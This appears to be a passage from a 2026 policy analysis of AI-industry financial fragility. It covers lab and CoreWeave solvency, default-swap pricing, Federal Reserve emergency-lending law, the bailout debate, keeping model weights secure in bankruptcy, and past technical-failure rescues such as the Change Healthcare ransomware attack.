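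None of this measures solvency. Like Cedar, the invented bank that was liquid but insolvent, a lab with plenty of cash might keep paying its bills for years after it became insolvent. A lab's solvency depends partly on the value of the computing it has promised to buy. If Anthropic could resell all of it at the contract price, it would lose nothing on those promises. If it could resell only at 20 percent less, it would lose $64 billion on the $320 billion of obligations in its table, and $179 billion on the full $895.4 billion.

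Anthropic's revenue from customers is the main evidence that it is sound. Tom's Hardware calculates that it kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, or 66 cents after partner fees and marketing as well. It generated $5.6 billion of free cash flow in the first nine months of 2026, so it is not using up its cash. Shareholders, who are paid only after creditors, valued the company at more than $1 trillion when it listed, so they expected its assets to be worth far more than its debts. That valuation is good evidence that Anthropic was solvent in November 2026, but the share price could fall within days in a panic.

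Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) accepts most of this but adds that Anthropic can recoup its spending on computing only if its yearly revenue reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Revenue grew by 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third. Burry says it must grow by 11.6 percent a month through 2027, which he calls "supernormal". That is 39 percent a quarter, slower than the third quarter's growth, but few companies of this size have kept up such a pace for long.

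Outsiders can't make the same calculation for OpenAI, which has postponed its listing until 2027 and has not published a prospectus. Business Today has reported that OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and losses of $10.9 billion. To work out how long OpenAI could last, outsiders would also need its cash balance and the dates of its payments.

### CoreWeave's interest bill

CoreWeave has the opposite problem, because it has long contracts with strong customers but little room to pay its debts. It borrows to buy Nvidia chips and rents out the computing power. *הימורים על פשיטת רגל*, in the Israeli newspaper Globes, reports that revenue reached $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 168 percent in a year. Operating income was $207 million, less than 6 percent of revenue, and covered only about a quarter of net interest, which was $846 million, or 23 percent of revenue.

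Over nine months, CoreWeave spent $23.6 billion in cash on property and equipment, while its operations brought in $5.6 billion. It owed $47.5 billion at the end of September, of which nearly $11 billion is due in 2027. *CoreWeave Aktie* (2026) puts the total at $66.2 billion with leases included.

Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, argues that the company's backlog, the revenue it expects from signed contracts, more than covers its debts. Globes puts the backlog at $132.5 billion. But much of that money will have to pay for chips, buildings and electricity, which Intrator's comparison leaves out. At the third quarter's margin, the whole backlog would produce about $7.5 billion of operating income, less than two years of interest at the rate the company expects for the fourth quarter. Margins may well improve once new data centres are full, since CoreWeave pays for much of its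 equipment before customers use it.

If CoreWeave stopped building, its operations would bring in about $7.5 billion a year at the rate of the first nine months, about $3.5 billion less than the debt due in 2027. The company had $5.7 billion of unused credit in September, which would cover the gap if lenders allowed that use. Its managers say it can meet its obligations for the coming year. But it could not then deliver all the computing that its backlog depends on, so it has to keep borrowing to earn the revenue it has already promised its lenders.

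Lenders are still willing to lend if the security is good enough. The Business Times' *CoreWeave kicks off sale of US$4.3 billion loan tied to Meta* reports that banks began selling the Meta-backed loan at 3.25 percentage points above a benchmark rate, while CoreWeave's unsecured bonds due in 2032 yielded about 16.7 percent. Cape Fear Advisors read seven of CoreWeave's loan agreements and found that the money from each deal pays that deal's own loan first, and the parent company is left with the unsecured debts. The firm estimates that 43 to 62 percent of the principal due in 2027 falls outside these protected arrangements.

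CoreWeave's trouble is therefore unlikely to be a simple shortage of cash. It can still borrow against good collateral, but there is doubt about whether enough will be left for its other creditors. More secured lending would help it build, but would also add to the debt that must be repaid before its unsecured creditors.

### What default insurance can tell an official

A credit default swap is a form of insurance against a borrower's failure to pay. On 25 November 2026, insuring CoreWeave's debt for five years cost 13.14% of the insured amount per year (1,314 basis points), according to *KI-Schulden* (2026).

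To turn this price into a probability, one has to assume what the debt will be worth after a default. Traders commonly assume 40 percent of its face value. The insurer would then pay out 60, and it breaks even if the yearly rate of default, h, satisfies:

h × 60 = 13.14, so h = 0.219

If the risk is constant over time, the probability that the company survives five years is e^(−5h) = e^(−1.095) = 0.33, so the probability of default is 67 percent. *KI-Schulden* reports 68 percent from a fuller model. For the price of 1,194.5 basis points in ABC Money's *CoreWeave Credit Default Swaps Hit Record 1,038bp* (2026), the same method gives 63 percent, which agrees with the "more than 60%" reported in October. The figure in the last section, also for 25 November, was more than 70 percent, which shows how much the result can vary with the price source and the assumptions.

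The assumed value after default has a large effect:

| Value of 100 of debt after a default | Insurer pays | Implied chance of default within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 56% |
| 40 | 60 | 67% |
| 60 | 40 | 81% |

The same price therefore fits both a company that will probably default but repay much of its debt and one that is less likely to default but would repay little. This resembles the difference between illiquidity and insolvency, since a solvent company that missed a payment should eventually repay nearly everything. The insurance pays out after either kind of failure, so its price doesn't show which one investors fear.

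CoreWeave's bond prices are a little more informative. A bond due in 2031 traded at about 74 cents on the dollar on the same day. Investors who expected to recover 80 or 90 cents even after a default would have paid more, so they seem to fear a substantial loss. But a disorderly bankruptcy can also cause such a loss, as the arguments over Lehman Brothers show.

The premium also includes a reward to the insurer for taking the risk, so it overstates the expected rate of default. Insurance on Alphabet, Google's parent, cost 93.7 basis points in late November. The same formula gives Alphabet a 7.5 percent chance of default within five years, which is hard to believe for such a profitable company. If half of CoreWeave's premium were such a reward, the company's implied chance of default would fall to 42 percent. *KI-Schulden* adds that the insurance trades thinly, so a few deals can move the price.

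Investors were probably selling CoreWeave's 2031 bond because they doubted the company, not because they needed cash themselves. In March 2020 insured corporate bonds yielded far more than government debt, a sign that sellers were desperate for cash. CoreWeave's bond yielded 17.91 percent on 25 November. After paying 13.14 percent for insurance, a buyer would have kept 4.77 percent, slightly less than the 5.19 percent that ten-year US government bonds yielded in mid-October. The dates and maturities don't match exactly, but there is no sign of a gap as large as the one in 2020.

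### Circular deals and forced sales

A failure at one AI company could spread because many of these companies are one another's investors, suppliers and customers. In a circular deal, a supplier puts money into a customer that then spends much of it on the supplier's products. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reviewed 14 such deals, which involved $300 billion of equity, $650 billion of debt and $1.4 trillion in revenue commitments. Amazon and Google, for example, own stakes in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it.

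Suppose a chipmaker invests 20 a year in a lab, whose customers pay it 30. The lab spends all 50 on computing from a cloud company, which keeps 10 for its own costs and buys the chipmaker's chips with the other 40. Then the lab's customers cut their spending by 15. If the chipmaker keeps investing, its chip sales fall from 40 to 25. If the chipmaker instead loses confidence and withholds its 20, the lab can spend only 15 and chip sales fall to 5, so a cut of 15 in customer spending has led to a drop of 35 in chip sales.

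An emergency lender could temporarily replace the chipmaker's 20, but it couldn't create the missing 15 of customer demand. In real accounts, the supplier's investment and the customers' money are hard to separate because both end up as revenue at the cloud company. A long list of signed contracts is less reassuring if some customers can pay only while their suppliers keep funding them.

CoreWeave connects several of these companies. The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave’s Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?* reports that Meta has committed $35 billion to it and OpenAI about $22 billion. Nvidia sells it chips, owns part of it and has agreed to buy its unused computing capacity until April 2032. If OpenAI cut its spending, CoreWeave would have less money to repay its lenders, and Nvidia could lose both chip sales and some of the value of its stake.

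Trouble can also spread between companies that have never dealt with each other, if the same investors own both. A fund may have to sell its holdings because its investors want their money back or because it has borrowed. The hedge fund Situational Awareness, which invests in companies that stand to gain from AI, was forced to sell holdings in July 2026.

Suppose a fund has $100 of its own and borrows $100 to buy shares worth $200, and its lender will not let the debt exceed half the value of the shares. If prices fall by 10 percent, the shares are worth $180 and the fund still owes $100. It has to sell $20 of shares and repay the lender, which leaves $80 of debt against $160 of shares. The sale pushes prices down further, which may force other funds with borrowed money to sell whatever they own, including shares in companies whose business has not changed.

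Rules can force investors to sell even when they have not borrowed. UA.News' *CoreWeave CDS spreads exceeded 1,000 bps* reports analyst Jim Reid's warning that a downgrade of Oracle, a large software and cloud company with heavy AI debts, could force sales by investors who are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds. A central bank can ease this selling pressure, as the Federal Reserve did in 2020, if the bonds will eventually be repaid.

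### Reasons for thinking the sector sound

Analysts who are fairly calm about AI debt point to demand. Gavan Nolan of S&P Global Market Intelligence says demand for CoreWeave's services is not in doubt, though he worries about how much cash the company uses. Deutsche Bank estimates about two-thirds of CoreWeave's backlog comes from investment-grade customers, including Microsoft and Meta. If CoreWeave went bankrupt, those customers would probably still want the computing, so another company could take over the data centres.

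Analysts at Gartner are much more pessimistic. They expect data-centre operators to need $8.5 trillion to cover their costs through 2030, while AI revenue from companies and consumers reaches only $3.6 trillion. They think this will force more than 80 percent of the smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI to stop operating independently. Some could sell themselves to stronger rivals without defaulting, but no lender can fix the revenue shortage that Gartner forecasts.

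In October 2025 the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, argued that the AI boom did not rely on debt, so a crash would hurt shareholders without necessarily spreading to banks. This argument has since become weaker. *CoreWeave Anleihen* (2026) cites a Reuters count of more than $500 billion in AI-related debt issued in 2026. Large cloud companies issued $279 billion of it, more than two and a half times as much as they did in 2025. But these companies have established profits and can repay from other business if AI disappoints.

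Lenders also seem to be distinguishing between strong and weak borrowers. The same Reuters analysis found that over three months the large cloud companies typically paid 0.18 percentage points more than safe benchmarks, while CoreWeave paid 5.57 points more on its unsecured bonds. In a general panic, lenders would abandon both groups. Their current behavior looks more like the selective withdrawals by German banks in 1931.

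## Who could lend to a failing AI company, and what happens if nobody does

If private lenders stop lending to an AI company, it could still turn to the Federal Reserve, the elected government or its suppliers. But the law restricts what the Federal Reserve and the government can do, and the suppliers may be in trouble at the same time.

### What the Federal Reserve may lend

The Federal Reserve routinely lends to banks. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act also lets it lend to other businesses in an emergency. In 2008 it used this power to help the investment bank Bear Stearns and the insurer AIG. Congress then rewrote the section in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

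Under the current law, as published by the Federal Reserve, at least five members of its board must vote for an emergency programme in "unusual and exigent circumstances", and the Treasury Secretary must approve it in advance. Borrowers must be unable to get adequate credit from banks, must not be insolvent, and must pledge enough collateral to protect taxpayers from losses. The programme must also have "broad-based eligibility", so it cannot be set up to help a single company avoid bankruptcy.

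Officials might have evaded this ban by putting several failing companies into one programme. In the rule that implements the law, the Federal Reserve (2015) therefore required at least five eligible borrowers and banned programmes designed to save one or more specific companies. It acknowledged that the rule would not permit loans like those to Bear Stearns and AIG.

A loan to one failing lab would therefore be illegal, even if the lab offered collateral that Bagehot would have accepted. A programme for AI debt in general is more likely to be legal, because the Federal Reserve may support "an identifiable market or sector of the financial system". The Fed cites the Term Asset-Backed Securities Loan Facility, a programme from the last financial crisis that made several thousand loans to support the market for securities backed by student loans, car loans and similar debt. A similar programme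 could support securities backed by data-centre rents.

| Proposal | Would section 13(3) allow it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A loan to one failing lab | No | It helps a single company |
| A programme for six labs close to bankruptcy | No | Its purpose is to prevent particular failures |
| Loans against securities backed by data-centre rents | Probably, in a general panic | Valuing the rents and the chips |
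| Purchases of investment-grade corporate bonds | Probably, in a general panic | It leaves out the weakest borrowers |

If chips lose a quarter of their value each year, as in the earlier example, a one-year loan against them needs a 25 percent haircut just to cover ageing. The programme would therefore mainly help companies that have long contracts with strong tenants. In November 2026 even CoreWeave could borrow against such a contract, so it would have been hard to argue that credit was unavailable.

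The legal test of insolvency is also narrower than a comparison of assets with debts. The statute treats borrowers as insolvent if they are in bankruptcy or a similar proceeding. The 2015 rule adds those that have generally failed to pay undisputed debts on time for 90 days, and lets the Federal Reserve judge solvency from audited accounts. But the Federal Reserve may also rely on a chief executive's certificate that the company is not in such a proceeding and has been paying its debts. Cedar, the invented bank with plenty of cash and a negative net worth, could truthfully sign this certificate, while Birch, which was solvent but short of cash, could not after three months of missed payments.

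Lawyers disagree about whether the Federal Reserve could repeat its 2020 bond purchases. Labonte (2021), in *The Federal Reserve's Response to COVID-19*, notes that a December 2020 law prohibited the Fed from reopening those programmes. *Unlucky*, by the law firm White & Case, finds almost no restriction on similar new ones. The law bars the Treasury from using its Exchange Stabilization Fund for a programme that is "the same" as an old one, so officials could change the design, find the money elsewhere, or do without Treasury money and take larger haircuts. This reading seems right, although larger haircuts would mean smaller loans.

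Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's current chair, criticised past rescues before Congress in July but did not rule out future intervention, according to Williams (2026) in *Warsh doesn't want more bailouts, but won't commit to no bailouts*. Pringle (2026) reports in *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* that by November Warsh's staff were preparing for AI outcomes ranging from a growth boom to attacks on critical infrastructure.

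### Public guarantees, shares and defence money

A government guarantee would let an AI company borrow more cheaply, because the government would repay lenders if the company could not. But an agency normally needs money from Congress to cover the losses it expects. If it guaranteed $100 billion of loans, expected a fifth of them to default and expected to lose 60 percent on those, it would need $12 billion in advance. Existing programmes can help finance the industry's power supply. In November 2025 the Department of Energy lent $1 billion to the power company Constellation to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft has agreed to buy.

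Buying new shares can make an insolvent company solvent, which a loan cannot do. The hypothetical lab that lost half its customers ended with assets of 50 and debts of 60. If the government pays the lab 15 for new shares, the lab will have assets of 65 and a net worth of 5. Even if those shares give the government full ownership, it has paid 15 for a company worth 5, and the other 10 has covered the creditors' loss.

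The US government acquired about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, largely in exchange for grants it had already promised. Horowitz writes in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* that President Trump has since floated taking a stake in Nvidia. The Townhall opinion column *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026) claims that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered the government 5 percent of his company. A gift of shares would give the government a financial interest in OpenAI's survival but bring OpenAI no cash.

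The Defense Production Act of 1950 is another possible source of money, since it provides for loans, guarantees and purchases to expand production needed for national defence. The president may not normally use its guarantees to prevent a bankruptcy, but can do so after certifying to Congress that the failure would seriously harm defence production. The act also lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers', so officials might use it to keep a lab's computers running while they look for a buyer for the lab. Horowitz, citing the Washington Post, writes that Pentagon officials discussed using the act in November 2026 to put pressure on Nvidia's board, a purpose unrelated to emergency finance.

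### Why a supplier is a weak last lender

Suppliers have already promised far more support than any government has. Mint's *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $250 billion financing* reported in July 2026 that Nvidia might guarantee about $250 billion so that OpenAI could lease a 10-gigawatt data-centre project in Ohio. The deal Nvidia signed covers about 4.25 gigawatts and caps the guarantee at $105 billion, according to its filing of 17 August (Avcioglu, 2026, *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee for OpenAI*). Both amounts come to about $25 billion per gigawatt, so Nvidia seems to have guaranteed a smaller first stage on similar terms. It may choose to support another 3.8 gigawatts later.

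The guarantee protects the landlord, SB Energy. If OpenAI becomes insolvent and defaults, Nvidia can take over the lease, have SB Energy look for another tenant, or start a sale. If the site then brings in less than a guaranteed minimum, Nvidia generally pays the difference. Suppose the minimum is 100. If OpenAI fails while demand for computing is strong, a new tenant may pay 80, so Nvidia loses 20. If demand has collapsed everywhere, the site may bring in only 40, so Nvidia loses 60 while its chip sales are also falling.

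OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for any such payment, but that promise will be worth little once OpenAI is insolvent. Nvidia also owns OpenAI shares. It invested $30 billion in the company, according to The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?*. Horowitz puts Nvidia's maximum exposure to all its guarantees at $118 billion.

Broadcom has made similar promises for Anthropic. It promised to share losses on the $63 billion financing and, according to Khaleej Times, backed as much as $29 billion of an earlier $35 billion one. Moody's considers Broadcom strong but warns that its risk would increase if it made several such deals in a short period.

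Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, according to Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*. This could finance about a third of Anthropic's $125.2 billion commitment to lease computing capacity for five years. But Anthropic warned in its prospectus that certain defaults could make a large part of its lease payments due immediately and limit its use of the loan, so the money might be unavailable when Anthropic most needed it.

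A supplier has some advantages as a lender. It knows the equipment, may know other customers who want it, and can probably absorb the failure of one customer in a healthy market. But it can't create money, and in a general collapse its revenue falls along with the value of its collateral. It may also keep lending to an insolvent customer to protect its sales. Anthropic told investors that Broadcom's roles as both supplier and source of finance create potential conflicts of interest.

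These guarantees would do little to help a lab that was about to close. Nvidia's guarantee generally takes effect only when each lease begins, and the site should start to open in 2028. Even then, the money would go to the landlord, and OpenAI would still have to find the cash to pay its staff.

### The argument over bailouts

In November 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested at a Wall Street Journal event that a government backstop could help finance data centres by lowering the cost of borrowing and letting companies borrow more against the same equipment. She wrote later that day that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that her use of the word had muddied the point.

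Altman then said that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres. He wrote that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions, and that if one company failed, others would carry on. He made an exception for American chip factories, for which OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees. He had earlier called the government an insurer of last resort for AI, but explained that he had meant for catastrophes that only a government could deal with, such as a huge cyber-attack.

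David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, promised "no federal bailout". He argued that the United States had at least five major companies building frontier models, so if one failed, others would take its place. Later that month he wrote that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth and that a reversal would risk a recession. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the White House to ask whether it planned to support AI companies with public money.

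Sacks's argument about replacements is persuasive if one lab has lost customers to the others. But if investors abandon all the labs at once, the replacements will be short of money too. Section 13(3) allows help in roughly the cases his argument does not cover, since it bars rescuing a single company but permits support for a market in a panic.

Those who consider the industry strategically necessary argue that the United States is competing with China and that its defence and economy will depend on having the best models. A general collapse could scatter research teams and leave data centres half built. Horowitz, who opposes a bailout, answers that national security can't excuse every company that borrowed too much or misjudged demand. The strategic argument is a reason to preserve chips, power supplies and skilled teams, but these can all pass to a new owner while the old shareholders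 lose everything. It is therefore a stronger case for spending public money to keep these resources together than for rescuing a particular company.

Opponents of a bailout have become better organised since then. Sherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, argues against rescues because he sees signs of a speculative bubble. House Democrats introduced their resolution at the end of October 2026. Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026) reports that the resolution urges the government to refuse any rescue of insolvent AI companies and to rule out emergency lending, capital injections and large payoffs for their executives. Senator Adam Schiff plans his own resolution.

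Some conservatives agree. The Townhall columnist supports the House resolution on free-market grounds, arguing that investors examine companies more carefully when they do not expect a rescue. Others use the word "bailout" much more broadly. *Comments from the Editors* (Raskin and Karlsson, 2026) applies it to a bill that would remove environmental reviews for data centres, although easier permits would not pay any company's debts.

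Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The resolutions may therefore pass in 2027, and Common Dreams reports that Greg Casar, one of the House sponsors, wants an early vote. But the resolutions are not binding, so Congress would have to change the law to take away the Federal Reserve's emergency power, and the Democratic majorities are too small to override a presidential veto. Democrats could still make it much harder for the administration to obtain new money.

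### A lab in ordinary bankruptcy

The sponsors of the House resolution want failed AI companies to go through ordinary bankruptcy. That process works reasonably well for most businesses, but it exists to settle debts, and a frontier lab also has to keep its model weights secure. Under general US bankruptcy law, the following steps would probably happen.

A failing lab would probably first miss a payment, which could let several lenders and suppliers demand their money at once. It could then file for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which stops most creditors from seizing its property. The lab's managers normally stay in charge, so they would still control the model weights, but they would need the court's permission to sell them.

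Physical control is more complicated, because copies of the weights may be on computers owned by cloud companies or lenders. These owners do not acquire the weights when the lab fails, but they will want payment for each additional month of service. If the lab gives up a lease, somebody must erase the weights before the owner takes back the machines. A lender that accepted the weights as collateral might ask the court for permission to take them, or bid for them at auction.

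If the lab can't afford to keep operating, the court may move the case to Chapter 7 liquidation. A trustee then replaces the managers and takes control of the weights. The trustee's main job is to raise money for creditors, which usually means selling to the highest bidder. That bidder may have weak security or little interest in preventing misuse.

The federal government can block some foreign buyers. A123 Systems, an American battery maker that had received federal grants, went bankrupt in 2012, and the Chinese company Wanxiang bought most of it after a national-security review. Another company bought its military business. A review of foreign buyers would not protect a failed AI company's model weights from a careless American buyer.

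Bankruptcy courts have some experience with sensitive assets. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, the court appointed an ombudsman to examine how a sale would affect customers' privacy. The Bankruptcy Code provides for an ombudsman when a sale involves personal data, but it has no equivalent for model weights.

### Who pays the guards

Wages for work done after a bankruptcy filing rank ahead of most older debts, but the lab can pay them only if it has cash. Lenders often have a claim on that cash and may object to spending it on anything that doesn't increase what they recover. Security engineers can find work elsewhere, and their shares in the lab may now be worthless.

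Creditors have a reason to spend too little on security. Suppose that guarding the weights for three months costs 30 and reduces the chance of theft by 10 percentage points. If a theft would cut the sale price by 100, guarding the weights saves the creditors only 10 on average, so they will prefer not to pay for it. If a theft would also do 1,000 of damage to other people, the same spending would save the public 100 on average, but the creditors would not receive that benefit. They have a similar reason to cut the staff who watch for customers misusing the model, since those staff bring in no revenue.

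Something similar happened when a waste-oil company went bankrupt. The trustee abandoned a contaminated site in New York because it was worth less than the cost of cleaning it up. He removed its 24-hour guards and shut down its fire-suppression system. In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of laws that protect the public from identified hazards. The ruling may not help much with model weights, because it depends on a law that specifically requires somebody to protect them.

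At this point, a shortage of money can become a security emergency. A later settlement can partly repay the lab's creditors, but if thieves copy the model weights in the weeks after the guards leave, nobody can retrieve the copies.

The lab's failure would also hurt its customers. Those that had paid in advance would become unsecured creditors, and those that had built software around the lab's model might have to rebuild and retest that software with another model. Customers who reach the model through Amazon or Google might keep their access longer, depending on those companies' contracts with the lab. A sudden shutdown would do the most harm where a customer had no tested replacement, for instance in a hospital's record system.

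### A loan for an orderly closure

A small loan could pay for security while the court decides what to do with the company. As a rough illustration, suppose a lab needs 400 security, monitoring and operations staff at $50,000 a month each, plus $10 million a month for secure storage, record-keeping and outside inspectors. That comes to $30 million a month, or $90 million for three months. In the middle case of the earlier calculation, Anthropic loses half its revenue and falls short by $66.6 billion a year, or about $182 million a day. Three months of security would therefore cost about as much as covering the whole company's shortfall for half a day.

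Serving customers would cost extra, but their payments might cover it. Anthropic's revenue is well above the direct cost of answering customers' requests, and a lab in bankruptcy could give up computing contracts it no longer needed. The suppliers' claims for the cancelled years would be added to the lab's other debts.

The three months would give customers time to move and the court time to find a buyer with adequate security. Staff could also erase surplus copies of the weights and preserve records that investigators might want. The loan should pay only for a fixed list of expenses, and none of it should go to shareholders or old creditors. It also needs a firm end date, by which the weights must be either transferred to an approved owner or deleted. Creditors would probably oppose deletion if anyone had offered to buy the weights, so the government might have to compensate them.

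Private lenders regularly lend to bankrupt companies, and a court can give them priority over existing creditors. One might lend $90 million if the weights seemed likely to sell for much more. If no private lender would, the Federal Reserve could not lend instead, because the loan would help a single company that was already in bankruptcy. The Treasury would need authority and money from Congress, as it had in 2009 when it financed General Motors through bankruptcy. That loan was far larger and was meant to save the business.

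A closer precedent is the British contractor Carillion, which went into liquidation in 2018. Its shareholders lost their investment, but the government paid to keep Carillion's public services running, including school meals and hospital cleaning, while other organisations took over the contracts.

American politicians and executives have debated whether to save AI companies but haven't discussed a loan to close one safely. The House resolution rejects emergency lending, so it might even rule out such a loan. Congress could avoid the problem by requiring labs to set the money aside while they are financially healthy, much as nuclear operators must show that they can pay to decommission their reactors. A $90 million reserve would be a very small expense for a lab with more than $100 billion in cash and short-term investments.

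## Technical failures and attacks that set off a demand for cash

A failing lab runs short of money first, and its security suffers afterwards. The technical problem can also come first, when a computer breaks down or an intruder disables it and sound businesses suddenly cannot pay their bills. Emergency money can then keep those businesses going until the computer is repaired. None of the three cases below began with an AI system, but a faulty or hostile AI agent could cause the same kinds of damage.

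| Case | What the money was for | What engineers had to repair | What stayed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of New York, 1985 | $22.6 billion overnight, to pay for bonds the bank could not pass on | A software fault and a damaged database | A day's interest and some disruption to trading |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | About $12.3 billion in loans and advances to medical providers | Most of a national billing system | The privacy of 192.7 million people, and treatment that patients missed |
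| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | A guarantee for a loan of up to £1.5 billion | The computers that ran factories and paid suppliers | Weeks of production |

### A software fault at the Bank of New York

The Bank of New York was one of four institutions that cleared most trades in US government bonds for the large Wall Street brokers. It received bonds from sellers and passed them on to buyers through Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's electronic transfer system. The bank paid for each bond from its account at the Federal Reserve when the bond arrived, and received payment into that account when it passed the bond on. The account was often overdrawn briefly during the day.

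*Discount Window Lending* (Ennis and Price, 2015) traces the failure to new software that could not handle 32,000 transactions, a number the bank reached on Wednesday 20 November 1985. Bonds kept arriving on Thursday, but the fault had damaged the bank's database, so its staff could not tell the New York Fed where to send them. The overdraft passed $20 billion by 2:15 p.m. and was nearly $30 billion by 8:30 p.m.

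The New York Fed kept Fedwire open past midnight so the bank could deliver more bonds and borrow from other banks. When Fedwire closed at 2:15 a.m., the New York Fed lent the bank $22.6 billion, one and a half times the bank's total assets. The bank had also miscalculated its position and overdrew its account by a further $1 billion. It fixed the fault and repaid the loan on Friday, and paid $5 million in interest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Volcker Tells of $30-Billion Bank ‘Glitch’*. The Fed charged 7.5 percent a year, so one day's interest on the loan alone would be about $4.7 million, consistent with that report.

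Lending a bank more than it owns would normally be reckless, but almost every dollar of this overdraft had paid for a government bond that a buyer was waiting to receive. Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker told Congress that the Fed held these bonds and that the bank had pledged further security (*Statement by Paul A. Volcker*, 1985). The Fed therefore did not have to rely on the damaged database to know what collateral it held.

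Volcker said that if the Fed had refused to pay for the arriving bonds, other firms would have run short of cash and asked for loans. Events on Friday morning gave his claim some support. By 11 a.m. the bank's overdraft had grown by another $2 billion, and the New York Fed stopped accepting bonds on the bank's behalf for about an hour and a half. Some other firms then became less willing or able to transfer bonds to one another.

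The loan was cheap, since banks were charging one another more than 7.5 percent that day. Volcker said other transactions between the Fed and the bank had happened to offset this subsidy. Ennis and Price worry that a bank that expects such help will spend too little on testing and backup systems, and that its customers will stop caring how reliable it is. They also question whether the Fed was protecting innocent bystanders, because all participants in the payments system have chosen their partners by contract.

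In 1985, Volcker thought a special penalty rate might be appropriate for large loans caused by a bank's own computer trouble. The Federal Reserve's *Policy to deal with exceptionally large borrowings from discount window* followed in May 1986. A high rate seems easier to justify for computer trouble than in a panic, because a bank can prevent many breakdowns by spending more on its systems but has little control over other people's fears.

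### Change Healthcare and the doctors who could not send bills

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, carries bills and payments between American medical providers and insurers. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *What We Learned*, it handles 15 billion claims a year, nearly 40 percent of all claims. On 21 February 2024 criminals disabled it with ransomware, software that scrambles files so the owner cannot use them. In *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (2024), UnitedHealth's chief executive told Congress that the criminals had entered nine days before deploying the ransomware, through a remote-access portal that required only a single login step. They copied data before scrambling the files.

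After the Change Healthcare cyberattack, doctors kept treating patients but could not bill many insurers. Most medical practices were presumably as solvent as before, since the insurers still owed them the money, but they needed cash for wages and rent. Senators Wyden and Warren note that UnitedHealth began offering interest-free loans nine days after the attack. It lent $9.03 billion in all, according to *Providers repay $5.8B in Change Healthcare cyberattack loans* in Becker's Hospital Review.

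Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, also paid providers in advance. The agency that runs it reported paying more than $2.55 billion to hospitals and similar institutions and $717 million to doctors and suppliers (CMS, 2024). By mid-June 2024 it had recovered more than 96 percent of this money.

UnitedHealth got its money back more slowly. Providers repaid $4.51 billion in 2024 and $1.68 billion in 2025, according to the cash-flow figures in edgar.tools' *UNITEDHEALTH GROUP INC*. That left about $2.84 billion, or 31 percent of the loans, unpaid at the end of 2025. Repayments slowed during 2025, from $1.29 billion in the first half to about $390 million in the second. UnitedHealth Group's *Form 10-K* shows that in the last quarter of 2025 the company set aside another $799 million for provider loans and other customer balances it might not collect. The filing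 does not give a separate figure for the loans.

One reason for the difference is that Medicare could deduct its advances from the claims it paid later, while UnitedHealth depended on providers to send the money back. Some providers may also have suffered losses that the loans could not cover. Suppose a clinic normally receives $50,000 a week from insurers and borrows $400,000 to get through eight weeks without payment. If the insurers later pay every claim, the clinic can repay the loan in full. If they reject a tenth because the clinic filed them late or lost the paperwork, it is $40,000 short.

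The attack also made it harder to decide how much to lend. Witty admitted that some of UnitedHealth's early offers were too small because the company could not see how many claims each provider was sending to other insurers. Those providers needed quick loans based on their past income, with the amounts corrected once the data returned.

Meanwhile, engineers rebuilt Change Healthcare's systems from scratch, replaced thousands of laptops and moved some traffic to competitors. By 7 March, 99 percent of the pharmacies that had used the system could process claims again. Payment processing was still at about 86 percent of its earlier level when Witty testified on 1 May. The loans let providers wait for these repairs but did not speed them up.

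### What the ransom bought

UnitedHealth also paid a $22 million ransom, which according to HIPAA Journal was meant to ensure that the stolen records were deleted. The ransomware group kept the money and shut down without paying the affiliate it had worked with. The affiliate still had a copy of the records and took it to a second group, which demanded another ransom that UnitedHealth did not pay. According to Government Technology, Witty acknowledged that he could not confirm that the hackers had deleted all the data.

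A victim who pays for a decryption key can test it immediately, but has no way to check a thief's promise to delete stolen data, because the thief may have kept another copy. The ransom was therefore a much worse use of money than the loans, though it was far smaller. Change Healthcare's latest count of the people affected is 192.7 million. UnitedHealth offered them two years of free credit monitoring, which may limit fraud but cannot make their records private again.

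Patients lost treatment as well as privacy. Wyden and Warren describe people with diabetes, mental illness or cancer who could not afford their medicines because the attack had interrupted the schemes that helped them pay. A loan to their doctor would not have paid for those medicines. Giving the patients money at the time could have helped, but money now cannot restore the weeks of treatment they missed.

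### A guarantee that Jaguar Land Rover left unused

Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), Britain's largest carmaker, shut down its computers after a cyberattack at the end of August 2025, and its factories stopped for more than a month. The UK Government backed a £1.5 billion loan to JLR, saying the support would "give certainty to its supply chain" (*Government backs Jaguar Land Rover with £1.5 billion loan guarantee*). The loan was to come from a commercial bank and be repaid over five years, with a guarantee from the government's export credit agency (Leggett, 2025, *UK Government gives Jaguar Land Rover £1.5 billion loan guarantee*). The money was to go into JLR's reserves, and JLR was then to support its suppliers.

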